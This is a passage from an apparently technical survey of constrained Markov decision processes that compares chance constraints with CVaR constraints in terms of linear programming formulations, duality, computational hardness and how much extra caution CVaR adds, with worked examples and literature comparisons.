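By contrast, a robot that tosses one coin at the start and then makes both moves in the same direction never collides. The problem comes from multiplying probabilities. The chance of taking an action in a state is the chance of reaching that state, which depends on the policy's earlier choices, times the chance that the policy picks the action there.

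In *Measurized Markov Decision Processes*, Adelman and Olivares-Nadal (2024) compare their formulation with an earlier one by Shreve and Bertsekas. The decision variable in the earlier formulation is the joint distribution of states and actions, while in theirs it is the distribution of actions given the state, which they find simpler to interpret. They prove that the two formulations are equivalent, but this does not guarantee that both are convex.

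The table summarises how each quantity behaves under the three kinds of averaging. "Not convex" means not convex in general.

| What one averages | Mean cost | Violation probability | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs, scenario by scenario | linear | not convex | convex |
| Distributions of cost | linear | linear | concave |
| Policy parameters | not convex | not convex | not convex |

### Linear programs on the augmented state

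An occupancy measure gives how often a policy is expected to visit each state-action pair. When the constraint limits mean cost, the expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of the measure's entries, so a planner who knows the transition probabilities can solve a linear program. Once the state includes the cost so far, the same approach works for the chance constraint and, with one complication, for CVaR. We derive both programs from the definitions and then compare them with published results.

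Suppose costs are whole numbers. Let y(h, s, k, a) be the probability that at step h the agent is in state s, has accumulated cost k and takes action a. The planner maximises

Σ r(s, a) · y(h, s, k, a)

over all nonnegative y that match the starting distribution and conserve probability from one step to the next:

Σₐ y(h + 1, s′, k′, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · y(h, s, k, a)

The sum on the right runs over every s, k and a with k + c(s, a) = k′. Any solution gives a policy in which the agent, in each situation, picks action a with probability proportional to y(h, s, k, a). Mixtures need no separate treatment, because the occupancy measure of a mixture is the average of the occupancy measures of its parts.

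Let p(k) be the probability that the episode ends with total cost k. It is a sum of entries of y from the last step. The chance constraint then adds a single linear row to the program:

Σ p(k) ≤ α, summed over all k > d

The CVaR constraint adds this row:

ν + (1/α) · Σ (k − ν)⁺ · p(k) ≤ d

For a fixed ν, the numbers (k − ν)⁺ are known, so the row is linear. If ν were also a variable, the row would contain products of unknowns. The planner can avoid this by solving one program for each candidate ν and keeping the best result.

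The planner does not have to try many values of the threshold ν. VaR is always a best threshold, and it is always an attainable cost no greater than CVaR, which must itself be at most d. With whole-number costs and a budget of 25, the planner therefore solves 26 programs, for ν = 0, 1, …, 25, and the feasible set of the CVaR constraint is the union of 26 convex sets. In the one-shot problem with 100 scenarios, the feasible set of the chance constraint was a union of about 75 million. When the decision is a policy, the chance constraint becomes convex and the CVaR constraint stops being convex, but this is much easier to handle than the chance constraint's nonconvexity was in the one-shot problem.

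Each of the 26 programs is also no larger than the one for the chance constraint. Under a chance constraint, all totals above d can share one "failed" level, and under CVaR with a fixed ν, all totals at or above ν can likewise share a level, because each further unit of cost then adds exactly one unit of excess. The program counts this excess at the step where it arises, as in the method of Muni and colleagues.

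The three-step example, with a budget of 1 and α = 0.05, is small enough to solve by hand. The chance constraint gives a reward of 2.73. For CVaR there are two programs:

- With ν = 0, the row requires E[C] ≤ 0.05. Each risky action costs 0.2 on average, so the agent can take only 0.25 risky actions per episode, and it earns 0.25.
- With ν = 1, the row requires the expected excess over 1 to be zero. The agent takes risks until it incurs a cost and then plays safe, so it earns 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44.

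The best reward under the CVaR constraint is therefore 2.44. A planner who tried only ν = 0 would conclude that the constraint allows almost no reward.

### What the literature has established

Haase and Kiefer (2014) study the nearest published counterpart of the first program in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*. They ask whether some policy keeps the total cost within a budget with a given probability. They add the accumulated cost to the state, treat all costs above the budget as the same, and solve the resulting finite process by linear programming. Their problem has no separate reward, so a deterministic policy is enough. If a reward to maximise is added, their probability requirement becomes the single constraint row above.

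For CVaR, *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) constructs a separate augmented process for each fixed value of the risk measure's parameter, with the accumulated cost included in the state. This splits the problem in the same way as using a separate program for each threshold.

Borkar and Jain studied the constrained version in *Risk-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2014), which Adelman and Olivares-Nadal describe as using a finite-horizon process with a bound on the CVaR of the accumulated cost. Borkar and Jain proposed an iterative planning algorithm, sketched a learning variant, and proved that the variant converges to the optimal policy. This convergence does not imply that the problem is convex, since trying every threshold also finds the optimum.

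Haskell and Jain (2012) came closer to a convex formulation by changing the constraint. In *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*, they require the agent's distribution of rewards to dominate a benchmark distribution, meaning that everyone who prefers more to less and dislikes risk would accept it in place of the benchmark. They show that this gives linear constraints on the occupancy measure, so a linear program finds the best policy.

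Dominance and CVaR constraints can both be written in terms of the expected shortfall below a threshold. Dominance requires this shortfall to be no worse than the benchmark's at every threshold. Each threshold gives a linear condition, and a set defined by linear conditions is convex. A CVaR constraint requires its condition to hold for at least one threshold, which gives a union of sets that need not be convex. A designer who can name an acceptable benchmark distribution could therefore use dominance to limit the tail and keep a linear program. But Haskell and Jain's result concerns the distribution of rewards across steps in a process that runs forever. Constraining the total reward for an episode would again need the augmented state.

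In 2015 Haskell and Jain addressed CVaR directly. Muni and colleagues say this method discretises occupancy measures on the augmented state and solves a non-convex program through a sequence of linear programs, and they consider it computationally heavy.

Nested CVaR, which applies the risk measure at each step, does not restore a linear program either. *Constrained Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (Ahmadi et al., 2021) formulates problems with such constraints as difference-of-convex programs, in which one convex function is subtracted from another. Solvers for these programs usually find good solutions but cannot guarantee the best one. The formulation reduces to the usual linear program when the objective and constraints are expected costs.

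### Why papers call chance constraints non-convex

Lu and Yi write that a chance constraint breaks the structure that makes ordinary constrained problems tractable, and that its feasible set is generally non-convex. They are describing the occupancy measure on the original states, which does not record accumulated cost, so their claim is consistent with the linear program above.

Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and each unsafe step costs 1. Under one policy, every episode has exactly one unsafe step. Under another, one episode in 100 is unsafe throughout and the others are entirely safe. If there is only one safe and one unsafe state-action pair, the two policies visit each pair equally often on average, so they have the same occupancy measure. But the first policy never exceeds a budget of 25, while the second exceeds it in 1% of episodes. No formula, linear or not, can therefore compute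 the violation probability from the occupancy measure alone. Lu and Yi address this by tracking the remaining budget, which restores a linear recursion for any fixed policy.

Other papers call the problem non-convex because they allow only deterministic policies. Mixing two deterministic policies gives a randomised one, so the set of allowed policies is not convex, whatever the constraint. Still others optimise network weights, and the example of the robot passing the obstacle shows why that problem is non-convex. Shen and colleagues avoid the difficulty with weights in theory by choosing a probability distribution over them. The expected reward and the probability of staying safe are then both averages over that distribution, so the problem is linear, and they prove that some mixture of two policies is optimal. However, the linear problem has infinitely many dimensions, and an algorithm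 still has to find the two policies.

A chance constraint is also linear, without any change to the state, if the designer limits the probability of being unsafe at each step separately, because that probability is a sum of occupancy entries for the step. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) notes that such limits are popular for tasks with no end, because under mild assumptions the probability of staying safe forever is zero. For tasks of finite length, it argues for the joint chance constraint, which needs the safety flag described earlier.

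### Duality

The penalty method from the opening section maximises the reward minus λ times the amount by which the cost exceeds its limit. The dual value is the smallest value of this maximum over all λ. It is never below the best reward under the constraint, and the difference between the two is the duality gap. If the gap is zero, finding the right penalty is in principle as good as solving the constrained problem.

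*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain et al., 2019) proves that the duality gap is zero when the constraints limit expected costs and some policy satisfies them strictly (Slater's condition). The key step uses an equivalent linear program to show that the best achievable reward is a concave function of the limits. The result holds even though the problem is non-convex in the policy.

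A violation probability is an expected cost on the augmented state, so the same reasoning applies to a chance constraint. In the three-step example, the dual value is 2.73, reached at λ = 5, and the best randomised policy also earns 2.73. The best deterministic policy earns 2.68, which leaves a gap of 0.05 to the dual value.

With CVaR the gap can be large even for randomised policies. Suppose an agent makes one choice between a safe action, which earns and costs nothing, and a bold action, which earns 10 and always costs 50. Let d = 25 and α = 0.1. If the agent takes the bold action with probability w ≤ 0.1, CVaR is 500w. The agent may therefore take the bold action in at most 5% of episodes, which earns 0.5 on average.

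With a penalty of λ = 0.2 per unit of CVaR above 25 in place of the constraint, always playing safe scores 0 + 0.2 × 25 = 5, and always being bold scores 10 − 0.2 × 25 = 5. The correct policy scores only 0.5. The dual value is 5, ten times what the agent can achieve under the constraint. An algorithm that finds the best policy for each λ would select always playing safe when λ is above 0.2 and always being bold when it is below, so it would never find the correct mixture.

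Fixing the threshold first removes the gap. At ν = 0 the constraint becomes 500w ≤ 25, and with λ = 0.02 the dual value is 0.5, as it should be. (Under a chance constraint, the agent may be bold in 10% of episodes and earns 1, and the dual value is also 1.)

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, give duality results with the same structure. Optimized certainty equivalents are risk measures that, like CVaR, involve optimising over a threshold. Lee and colleagues prove strong duality for each fixed set of thresholds under Slater's condition. They then search over thresholds outside the dual problem, and assume that this condition holds throughout some range of thresholds that includes the best one. They call this a partial Lagrangian relaxation because only the policy and the penalties enter the dual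 problem.

The result extends approximately to neural networks. If a network can represent every policy to within an error ε, restricting the search to that network lowers the dual value by at most an amount of order ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This assumes that the algorithm finds the best weights for each penalty, and finding them is a non-convex problem.

Lee and colleagues criticise earlier work, including that of Chow and colleagues, for not showing a meaningful relation between the original problem and its relaxation. Chow and colleagues optimise the policy and the threshold together for each penalty, the arrangement that produced the gap above. However, they claim only that a local saddle point of the penalised problem gives a locally optimal policy, and the gap does not refute this.

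However, Lee and colleagues constrain the CVaR of the cost of a single step, drawn at random from all the steps the policy takes, rather than the CVaR of the episode cost. This lets them keep the original state and use standard algorithms, but their constraint cannot distinguish the two policies with 100 steps. Under either policy, a random step is unsafe with probability 0.01, so at α = 0.1 the CVaR of the step cost is 0.1, or 10 when multiplied by 100 steps. But the CVaR of the episode cost is 1 for the first policy and 10 for the second.

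The per-step figure can be too high but never too low. CVaR is subadditive, so the CVaR of the total is at most the sum of the CVaRs at each step. It is also concave in the distribution, so the average of those CVaRs is at most the CVaR of a step drawn at random. A limit on Lee and colleagues' measure, scaled by the number of steps, therefore also limits the CVaR of the episode. This is a conservative approximation that makes planning easier, as CVaR itself was meant to be for the chance constraint.

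### How hard planning is

The augmented state space can be so large that the linear program is impractical to solve. A budget of 10,000 dollars, measured in cents, has a million levels, although that number takes only 20 binary digits to write down. Haase and Kiefer therefore call the linear programming method pseudo-polynomial, meaning that its running time is polynomial in the budget's numerical value but exponential in the number of digits.

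They also prove that the growth is unavoidable in the worst case. Deciding whether some policy meets a budget condition with a given probability is EXP-complete, so no algorithm can always do it in time polynomial in the length of the input. Unlike most hardness results, this one does not rely on an unproven assumption such as P ≠ NP. If the process can never return to an earlier state, the problem is PSPACE-complete and therefore at least as hard as any problem in NP. These results cover conditions that combine several inequalities on the total cost. But even with a single budget, a fixed policy and no loops, checking whether the budget is met with the given probability is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

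CVaR does not escape this difficulty. For whole-number costs,

P(C > d) = E[(C − d)⁺] − E[(C − d − 1)⁺]

when d is a whole number, because every episode over budget contributes exactly 1 to the difference. Anyone who could compute expected excesses quickly could therefore compute violation probabilities quickly too.

CVaR keeps an advantage when the planner approximates. Suppose the budget is 25 and the planner rounds each step's cost up to a multiple of 0.001 in an episode of 1,000 steps. The total rises by at most 1, so CVaR also rises by at most 1. The violation probability, however, can jump from 0 to 1, because a policy that always costs exactly 25 may exceed the budget after rounding. The planner can still bound the effect of rounding on a chance constraint, but only by shifting the budget. If the rounded cost exceeds 26 in at most 5% of episodes, the true cost does too. How much this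 matters depends on whether the designer would accept a budget of 26 instead of 25.

With discounting, the accumulated cost can take a continuum of values, so some rounding is hard to avoid. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, note that existing methods turn such problems into ordinary ones with a continuous state, then either discretise the state or approximate the value function. Feinberg and a co-author (2022) instead put the tail level in the state. They use convex analysis to compute a policy even though the agent, which knows this level at the start, cannot observe it after the first move. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) examines the limits of methods based on tail levels. For exact methods, *A Rigorous Risk-aware Linear Approach to Extended Markov Ratio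 Decision Processes* reports that Meggendorfer's 2022 algorithm for minimising CVaR takes exponential time overall, and that Borkar and Jain's method does not apply to infinite horizons.

Planning with deterministic policies is hard under both constraints, even when the costs are simple. In Lu and Yi's second knapsack problem, the agent selects the states where it will take a risk, and the only outcomes are success and failure. If failure costs 50 and success costs nothing, then at d = 25 and α = 0.1 the CVaR constraint limits the failure probability to 0.05, so the agent still has to solve the knapsack problem. The problem becomes easy if the agent can randomise. It ranks the states by reward per unit of added risk, takes the risky action in the best ones, and randomises in the last state, where the added risk only partly fits within the limit.

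The two types of constraint differ most when a problem has several constraints. On a given augmented state, each chance constraint adds one row to the same linear program, whereas each CVaR constraint adds a threshold to search over. Three CVaR constraints with 26 possible thresholds each therefore require solving 17,576 linear programs.

Křetínský and Meggendorfer show that some such growth is probably unavoidable. They study processes where the payoff depends only on which target state the agent reaches first. With one payoff, linear programming handles a CVaR constraint in polynomial time. This also covers episode costs if each combination of final state and total cost is treated as a separate target, so their result supports the method of trying each threshold. With several payoffs and a CVaR constraint on each, the problem is NP-complete. They explain that CVaR constraints can force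 an agent to play deterministically. For example, an agent that can use only policy A, policy B or a mix of the two has to choose A or B outright, and many such constraints together can require a series of yes-or-no choices. If all the constraints are chance constraints, a single linear program of polynomial size is enough, because each constraint limits the total probability of reaching certain targets.

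## How much conservatism CVaR adds

A policy that meets the CVaR constraint usually exceeds the cost limit less often than the chance constraint allows. A designer who uses CVaR as a substitute for the chance constraint therefore usually gets an agent that is more cautious than necessary. The CVaR constraint cuts the permitted violation probability by a factor of two to three for well-behaved costs, but the factor can be arbitrarily large when costs include rare disasters.

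### The effective violation probability

Suppose an agent's policy meets the CVaR constraint with equality, so that the CVaR of the cost C is d. The effective violation probability is the probability that C exceeds d, and the further it falls below α, the more conservative the constraint is. For a continuous cost, d is the average of the worst α fraction of outcomes, so the effective violation probability is α times the share of those outcomes that lie above their average.

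If the cost is uniformly distributed, the worst α fraction of outcomes is spread evenly between VaR and the maximum. Half of these outcomes exceed their average, the CVaR, so the effective violation probability is α/2.

If the cost C is exponential with mean m, then P(C > x) = exp(−x/m). Given that the cost exceeds any level, the excess is also exponential with mean m, so CVaR = VaR + m. The cost exceeds its CVaR with probability α/e, or about 0.37α.

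The Pareto distribution describes costs with a heavier tail. Here P(C > x) = (k/x)^a for every x above a minimum cost k, and a smaller index a makes extreme costs more common. The mean is finite only if a is above 1. CVaR is then VaR multiplied by a/(a − 1), which gives an effective violation probability of

α · ((a − 1)/a)^a

or α/4 when a = 2.

There is no such simple formula for a normal cost. At α = 0.05, CVaR is 2.063 standard deviations above the mean, and the cost exceeds that level with probability 0.0196.

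| Cost distribution | At α = 0.05 | At α = 0.01 | Share of α at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.0250 | 0.0050 | 50% |
| Normal | 0.0196 | 0.0038 | 39% |
| Exponential | 0.0184 | 0.0037 | 37% |
| Pareto, a = 3 | 0.0148 | 0.0030 | 30% |
| Pareto, a = 2 | 0.0125 | 0.0025 | 25% |
| Pareto, a = 1.1 | 0.0036 | 0.0007 | 7% |

Many other distributions fall within the range of the first three rows. Let X be the cost of a random outcome from the worst α fraction, and let G(x) be the probability that X exceeds x. Then G(X) is uniform between 0 and 1, so its mean is 1/2 and the mean of its logarithm is −1. If the density of the cost never rises in the tail, G is convex. By Jensen's inequality, G at the mean of X is then at most the mean of G(X), so at most half of the worst outcomes lie above their average. If log G is concave, Jensen's inequality gives log G at the mean of X a lower bound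 of −1, so at least a fraction 1/e of the worst outcomes lie above their average.

When both conditions hold, as they do for uniform, normal and exponential costs, a designer who asks for a violation probability of at most 5% gets one between 1.8% and 2.5%. Pareto costs fail the second condition because their tails decay more slowly than an exponential tail.

### Rare disasters and full budgets

The range above doesn't apply when the cost is usually zero and occasionally very large. Suppose C equals M with probability p and 0 otherwise, where M is above d and p is at most α. CVaR is then pM/α, so the constraint requires

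p ≤ αd/M

With d = 25 and α = 0.1, the constraint allows a cost of 26 with probability up to 0.096, which is almost the full α. It allows a cost of 40 with probability up to 0.0625, and a cost of 1,000 with probability up to 0.0025. In the last case, it allows one overrun in 400 instead of the nominal one in ten. Changing the high cost M can bring the effective violation probability arbitrarily close to α or to 0, so no fixed correction factor works for every distribution.

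A pure failure indicator is the case M = 1. Brudermüller and colleagues showed that limiting its CVaR to some β below 1 is the same as imposing a chance constraint at level αβ, so it makes little sense to call this constraint conservative. With the values in their experiments, α = 0.2 and β = 0.6, the permitted collision probability is 12%. Setting β = 1 would rule out nothing, because the CVaR of an indicator cannot exceed 1.

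The CVaR constraint can also forbid overruns altogether, even when no disaster is possible. If at least a fraction α of episodes cost d or more, then every outcome in the worst α fraction is at least d, and their average can be at most d only if none of them is higher. This happened in the three-step example, where the best policy under the CVaR constraint took risks until it had used its budget of 1, so 48.8% of its episodes ended with a cost of exactly 1. Its violation probability was 0, although the chance constraint allowed 0.05.

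Under a CVaR constraint, an agent can exceed its budget in some episodes only if it keeps some of its other bad episodes well below the budget to bring the average down. This matters in practice, especially when the cost counts unsafe steps, because an agent that seeks reward will often use its whole budget.

Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2022), in *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, prove that replacing a chance constraint with a CVaR constraint can leave no feasible decision, even when the original problem has a solution. In a simplified version of their example, a planner can buy at most 0.5 units of capacity. Demand is 1 with probability 0.04 and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.05, any positive capacity satisfies the chance constraint, because a shortfall occurs in only 4% of cases. But the CVaR of demand is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8, so the CVaR constraint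 requires at least 0.8 units, more than the planner can buy.

### The buffered probability of exceedance

A CVaR constraint can also be written as a limit on a probability that is larger than the probability of exceeding the budget. Rockafellar and Royset introduced this larger probability in structural engineering as the buffered failure probability, and Mafusalov and Uryasev later developed it as the buffered probability of exceedance.

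If we collect outcomes from worst to best until their average falls to d, the total probability collected is the buffered probability. This is the tail level at which CVaR equals d. If the overall mean is above d, the buffered probability is 1. CVaR falls as the tail level rises, so CVaR at level α is at most d exactly when the buffered probability is at most α. A CVaR constraint therefore limits the buffered probability to α, just as a chance constraint limits the ordinary probability to α.

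The formula is one that we have already met in deriving CVaR from a step function:

buffered probability = min over t > 0 of { E[(C − d + t)⁺] / t }

The best bounds found there, 0.096 for the first policy in the opening comparison and 0.128 for the second, are their buffered probabilities.

For a continuous cost, *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021) splits the buffered probability into the probability of failure and the probability of near-failure. Suppose the cost is exponential, d is 25 and the CVaR constraint holds with equality at α = 0.05. The worst 5% of episodes then cost more than about 18.7. This 5% consists of the 1.8% of episodes that fail by costing more than 25 and the 3.2% that are near-failures, costing between 18.7 and 25. The designer meant to allow 5% of episodes to fail, but near-failures count toward that 5%, so only 1.8% can fail.

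*Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* argues that engineers who think in failure probabilities may find this form of the constraint more natural than one about quantiles. The two forms are equivalent as constraints, but an agent that minimises one measure may choose differently from an agent that minimises the other. In the earlier choice between a cost of 26 in every episode and a cost of 200 in one episode out of 50, with d = 25 and α = 0.1, an agent that minimises CVaR chooses the first. An agent that minimises the buffered probability chooses the second, because the buffered probability is 1 for the first and 0.16 for the second.

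According to *Monotone Sharpe ratios and related measures of investment performance* (2018), Rockafellar and Royset reasoned partly by analogy. Quantiles and probabilities are inverses of each other, and CVaR is a better alternative to quantiles, so the inverse of CVaR might be a better alternative to probabilities. This argument will persuade only someone who already prefers CVaR to VaR. A second, practical reason is that gradients of the ordinary failure probability tend to be zero or undefined, as *Gradients and Subgradients of Buffered Failure Probability* (2021) points out. With a fixed list of scenarios, for example, a small change to a design usually moves no scenario across the limit, so the estimated probability stays the same until it jumps. The buffered probability also depends on how far each bad scenario is from the limit, so it responds to small changes.

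The gap between the two probabilities matters less for averages of many independent costs. *Minimization of a Class of Rare Event Probabilities and Buffer Probabilities* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, as the number of costs grows, the ordinary and buffered probabilities of the average exceeding a fixed level shrink at the same exponential rate. The buffered probability may still be a few times larger, but both have roughly the same number of zeros after the decimal point.

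### Loosening the constraint to match a target

An obvious remedy for the extra caution is to loosen α (as in the capacity example) or d until the measured violation rate reaches the target. For a 5% target, the tail level α that achieves this is 0.05e (about 0.136) for an exponential cost, 0.10 for a uniform cost, about 0.125 for a normal cost, and 0.20 for a Pareto cost with a = 2.

The right correction to α depends on the cost distribution, which changes with the policy. Suppose a designer calibrates on a policy with exponential costs and sets α to 0.136, where the measured violation probability is 5%. Further training then produces a policy that costs 26 with probability 0.13 and 0 otherwise. Its CVaR is 0.13 × 26 / 0.136 = 24.9, which is within the budget of 25, but the policy exceeds the budget in 13% of episodes. The loosened constraint guarantees only that the violation probability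 is at most 13.6%.

Loosening the budget is riskier than loosening α. With exponential costs and α = 0.05, the chance constraint at d = 25 corresponds to a CVaR budget of about 33.3. A policy that costs 33 in every episode meets that budget but exceeds the real budget of 25 every time. A designer who has to loosen something should therefore loosen α, which still leaves a weaker guarantee.

The Basel Committee's switch from VaR to CVaR illustrates the same point. The confidence level fell from 99% to 97.5%, so in the notation here α rose from 0.01 to 0.025. For a normally distributed loss, the old measure is 2.326 standard deviations above the mean and the new one is 2.338, so the higher tail level almost exactly offsets the stricter measure. For other losses, the match is worse:

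| Loss distribution | VaR, α = 0.01 | CVaR, α = 0.025 | Change | Probability of exceeding the new measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.990 | 0.988 | −0.3% | 1.25% |
| Normal, mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 2.326 | 2.338 | +0.5% | 0.97% |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 4.61 | 4.69 | +1.8% | 0.92% |
| Pareto, a = 2 and minimum 1 | 10.0 | 12.6 | +26% | 0.63% |

A bank with thin-tailed losses would report almost the same risk as before, while one with heavy-tailed losses would report about a quarter more. This is a good result if the purpose is to make banks hold more capital against severe losses. If the purpose were to keep the probability of exceeding the measure at 1%, the new rule would be too strict for some banks and too lenient for others.

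Calibration is safe if the designer audits the resulting policy against the chance constraint on fresh episodes, because that test is valid however the policy was found. But Brudermüller and colleagues warn against repeating the cycle until a policy passes. If each test has a 5% chance of approving a bad policy, and the designer submits ten bad policies, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A designer who tests several policies must therefore use stricter tests or more episodes.

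### When only the mean and variance are known

CVaR adds no conservatism when a designer knows only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the cost and wants a constraint that holds for every distribution with those values.

To see why, suppose the worst α fraction of outcomes averages μ + e. The remaining outcomes must then average μ − αe/(1 − α), or the overall mean would not be μ. Any spread within the two groups can only add to the variance, so

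σ² ≥ αe² + (1 − α) · (αe/(1 − α))² = αe²/(1 − α)

Solving for e gives the highest CVaR that is possible with this mean and standard deviation:

CVaR ≤ μ + σ · √((1 − α)/α)

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most d gives what Tangri and Calliess call the Cantelli constraint. They reach it from Cantelli's inequality, which says that for any λ > 0

P(C − μ ≥ λ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + λ²)

Setting λ = d − μ and requiring the right-hand side to be at most α leads to the same condition.

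A policy that meets the Cantelli constraint therefore meets the CVaR constraint, and so also the chance constraint, but the converses are false. The first policy in the opening comparison has a cost of 30 with probability 0.08, so its mean cost is 2.4 and its standard deviation is 8.14. At α = 0.1 the Cantelli multiplier is 3, and 2.4 + 3 × 8.14 = 26.8, which exceeds the budget of 25. This policy meets the CVaR constraint but not the Cantelli constraint, and the second policy, with a cost of 40, meets only the chance constraint.

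The bound on CVaR cannot be improved without further information. A cost with two possible values attains this bound if the higher value is μ + σ√((1 − α)/α) and occurs with probability α. Making the higher value slightly more likely, and slightly lower to keep the variance the same, makes it the VaR as well. The worst-case VaR and the worst-case CVaR over all distributions with a given mean and variance are therefore equal. Chen and colleagues and Tangri and Calliess both credit this result to a 2013 paper by Zymler, Kuhn and Rustem. When several safety conditions must hold jointly, the equality holds only if the overrun of each condition is multiplied by a well-chosen factor. Chen and colleagues point out that choosing the best factors is a non-convex problem.

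So if a guarantee must hold for every distribution with the known mean and variance, using CVaR adds no further conservatism. But such a guarantee is already very conservative, because it assumes nothing about the distribution's shape. The table shows how many standard deviations above the mean the budget must be at α = 0.02.

| Cost distribution | Chance constraint | CVaR constraint | Cantelli constraint |
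|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.66 | 1.70 | 7.00 |
| Normal | 2.05 | 2.42 | 7.00 |
| Exponential | 2.91 | 3.91 | 7.00 |

Replacing the chance constraint with CVaR adds at most one standard deviation here, and replacing CVaR with the Cantelli bound adds from three to more than five. The Cantelli gap widens as α shrinks because the Cantelli multiplier grows roughly as 1/√α. At α = 0.001 the multiplier is 31.6, compared with 3.09 for the chance constraint on a normal cost.

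Tangri and Calliess found that assuming a normal cost can badly underestimate the violation probability. In two of their simulated robot tasks, the budget typically lay 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations above the trained agents' mean cost. A normal distribution would put the violation probability at around one in a billion and one in ten million. The agents' average violation rates were 0.2% and 1.1%, about two million and 30,000 times higher. Cantelli's inequality gives limits of 2.6% and 3.8% at these distances, which are loose but correct.

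Knowing more about the cost can tighten the limit with little extra work. If the cost is never negative, the worst α fraction of outcomes contributes α times CVaR to the mean and the rest contribute at least zero, so CVaR is at most μ/α. For the first policy this gives 2.4/0.1 = 24, which is within the budget, so the mean alone is enough to certify a policy that the Cantelli constraint rejects.

### When the distribution is close to the data

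The two constraints can coincide under another kind of uncertainty. Suppose a designer has N recorded scenarios and wants the constraint to hold for every distribution within a chosen distance θ of the recorded one. Chen and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement, measured as probability times distance, needed to turn one distribution into the other.

A decision passes the robust chance constraint if pushing a fraction α of the scenarios over the budget takes a total movement of at least θ. Scenarios already over budget need no pushing, so they add zero to the total. Chen and colleagues show that the robust CVaR constraint uses the same total, except that each scenario already over budget subtracts its distance past the budget.

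Suppose the scenarios are recorded costs, with N = 100, α = 0.05 and θ = 0.1. One scenario is 20 over budget, and the next four are each 3 under it. Pushing those four over budget takes a movement of 4 × 3 / 100 = 0.12, which is more than θ, so the decision passes the chance constraint. The CVaR constraint also subtracts the 20 by which the first scenario is over budget. The total is then (12 − 20)/100 = −0.08, which is less than θ, so the decision fails.

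The difference disappears if the best decision under the chance constraint keeps every recorded scenario within budget, because there are then no overruns to count. This always happens when α is at most 1/N. With 100 scenarios and α = 0.01, for instance, a single recorded overrun would use up the whole allowance and leave no margin for θ. CVaR is therefore most likely to be an exact replacement when failures are very rare and data are scarce, which is often when engineers worry most about its conservatism.

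### How much reward the extra caution costs

A CVaR constraint can make violations much less likely than a chance constraint does, with little loss of reward. Suppose an agent earns a little extra for each unsafe step, each unsafe step costs 1, and unsafe steps occur independently over a long episode. The total cost is then roughly normal with a variance close to its mean. At d = 25 and α = 0.05, the chance constraint allows an average of about 18 unsafe steps and the CVaR constraint about 16.6. Under the CVaR constraint, the violation probability is about 60% lower, and the agent gives up only 8% of the extra reward.

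The loss is far greater if the extra reward comes from a gamble that incurs a cost of 1,000 when it fails. The chance constraint lets the gamble fail in 5% of episodes, while the CVaR constraint lets it fail in only 0.125%. If the extra reward is proportional to how often the agent gambles, the CVaR constraint removes 97.5% of it. In the three-step example, the agent used none of the permitted violation probability under the CVaR constraint, but its reward fell by only 11%, from 2.73 to 2.44.

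*Event Constrained Programming* measures the loss in a disease-control problem. A planner imposes isolation measures over 200 days and wants to keep the infected share of the population at or below 2%, except for a permitted fraction of the time. This fraction plays the role of α, but it is a share of time in one predicted epidemic, not a probability. The objective is total isolation, so lower is better.

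| Permitted time above the limit | Isolation, exact constraint | Isolation, CVaR | Extra isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10.51 | 28.81 | 174% |
| 10% | 18.35 | 28.81 | 57% |
| 5% | 26.75 | 28.81 | 8% |
| 1% | 28.74 | 28.81 | 0.2% |

The CVaR plan was the same in every row and never let infections exceed 2%. It used none of the allowance at any level, but the harm from this conservatism ranged from negligible to severe. The plan probably stayed the same because of the full-budget effect described earlier. If infections stay exactly at the limit for longer than the permitted fraction of the time, the CVaR constraint doesn't let them exceed it at all. The solvers found local optima, so the true differences may be somewhat larger or smaller.

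CVaR took about 0.13 seconds, while the exact constraint took between about three minutes and six hours. But speed alone did not justify using CVaR when the allowance was large, because a non-convex approximation called SigVaR, which replaces the step function with an S-shaped curve, found a plan with 11.19 units of isolation in five seconds at the 15% level. At 1%, SigVaR's plan had 29.88 units, slightly worse than CVaR's.

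Brudermüller and colleagues simulated a robot that crossed a space with moving obstacles and replanned its route several times a second. One version limited the estimated collision probability to 20%, and another used the CVaR constraint that amounts to a 12% limit. As the planner used more samples, collisions became very rare anyway, because constant replanning let the robot correct its course. The success rate of the CVaR version fell with more samples, while the ordinary chance constraint and the group's own version of it converged to the same rates. In this setting, the stricter limit reduced the number of completed trips without adding much safety.

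For learned policies, it is harder to tell how much reward is lost to the constraint and how much to the algorithm's failings. Tangri and Calliess trained agents under a 2% limit on the violation probability and compared several methods, including their Cantelli method and a CVaR method. On a navigation task where both of these met the limit in 87% of training runs, the average reward was 4.0 with Cantelli and 6.4 with CVaR, a difference not much larger than its statistical error. On a small grid world with icy tiles, the rewards were 0.67 and 0.93. These comparisons measure the reward lost by using a constraint more conservative than CVaR, not the reward lost by using CVaR instead of a chance constraint. The method that constrained the violation probability directly earned more, but its average violation rate was above 2% in every task, so some of its reward came from exceeding the limit.

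Tangri and Calliess also checked whether their agents had reached the boundary of the Cantelli constraint. On the navigation task, every run ended slightly beyond it, so the optimiser missed none of the reward that the constraint permitted. On the grid world, 22 of 30 runs stopped inside the boundary, so part of their lost reward was due to the optimiser, and a looser constraint would not necessarily have recovered it.

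## Learning to satisfy each constraint from samples

An agent that learns by trial and error has to estimate its violation probability or CVaR from the episodes it has run, and work out which actions to change. Both quantities depend on rare episodes, so a sample large enough to estimate expected reward well may be too small to estimate either quantity well.

### Two penalties and their gradients

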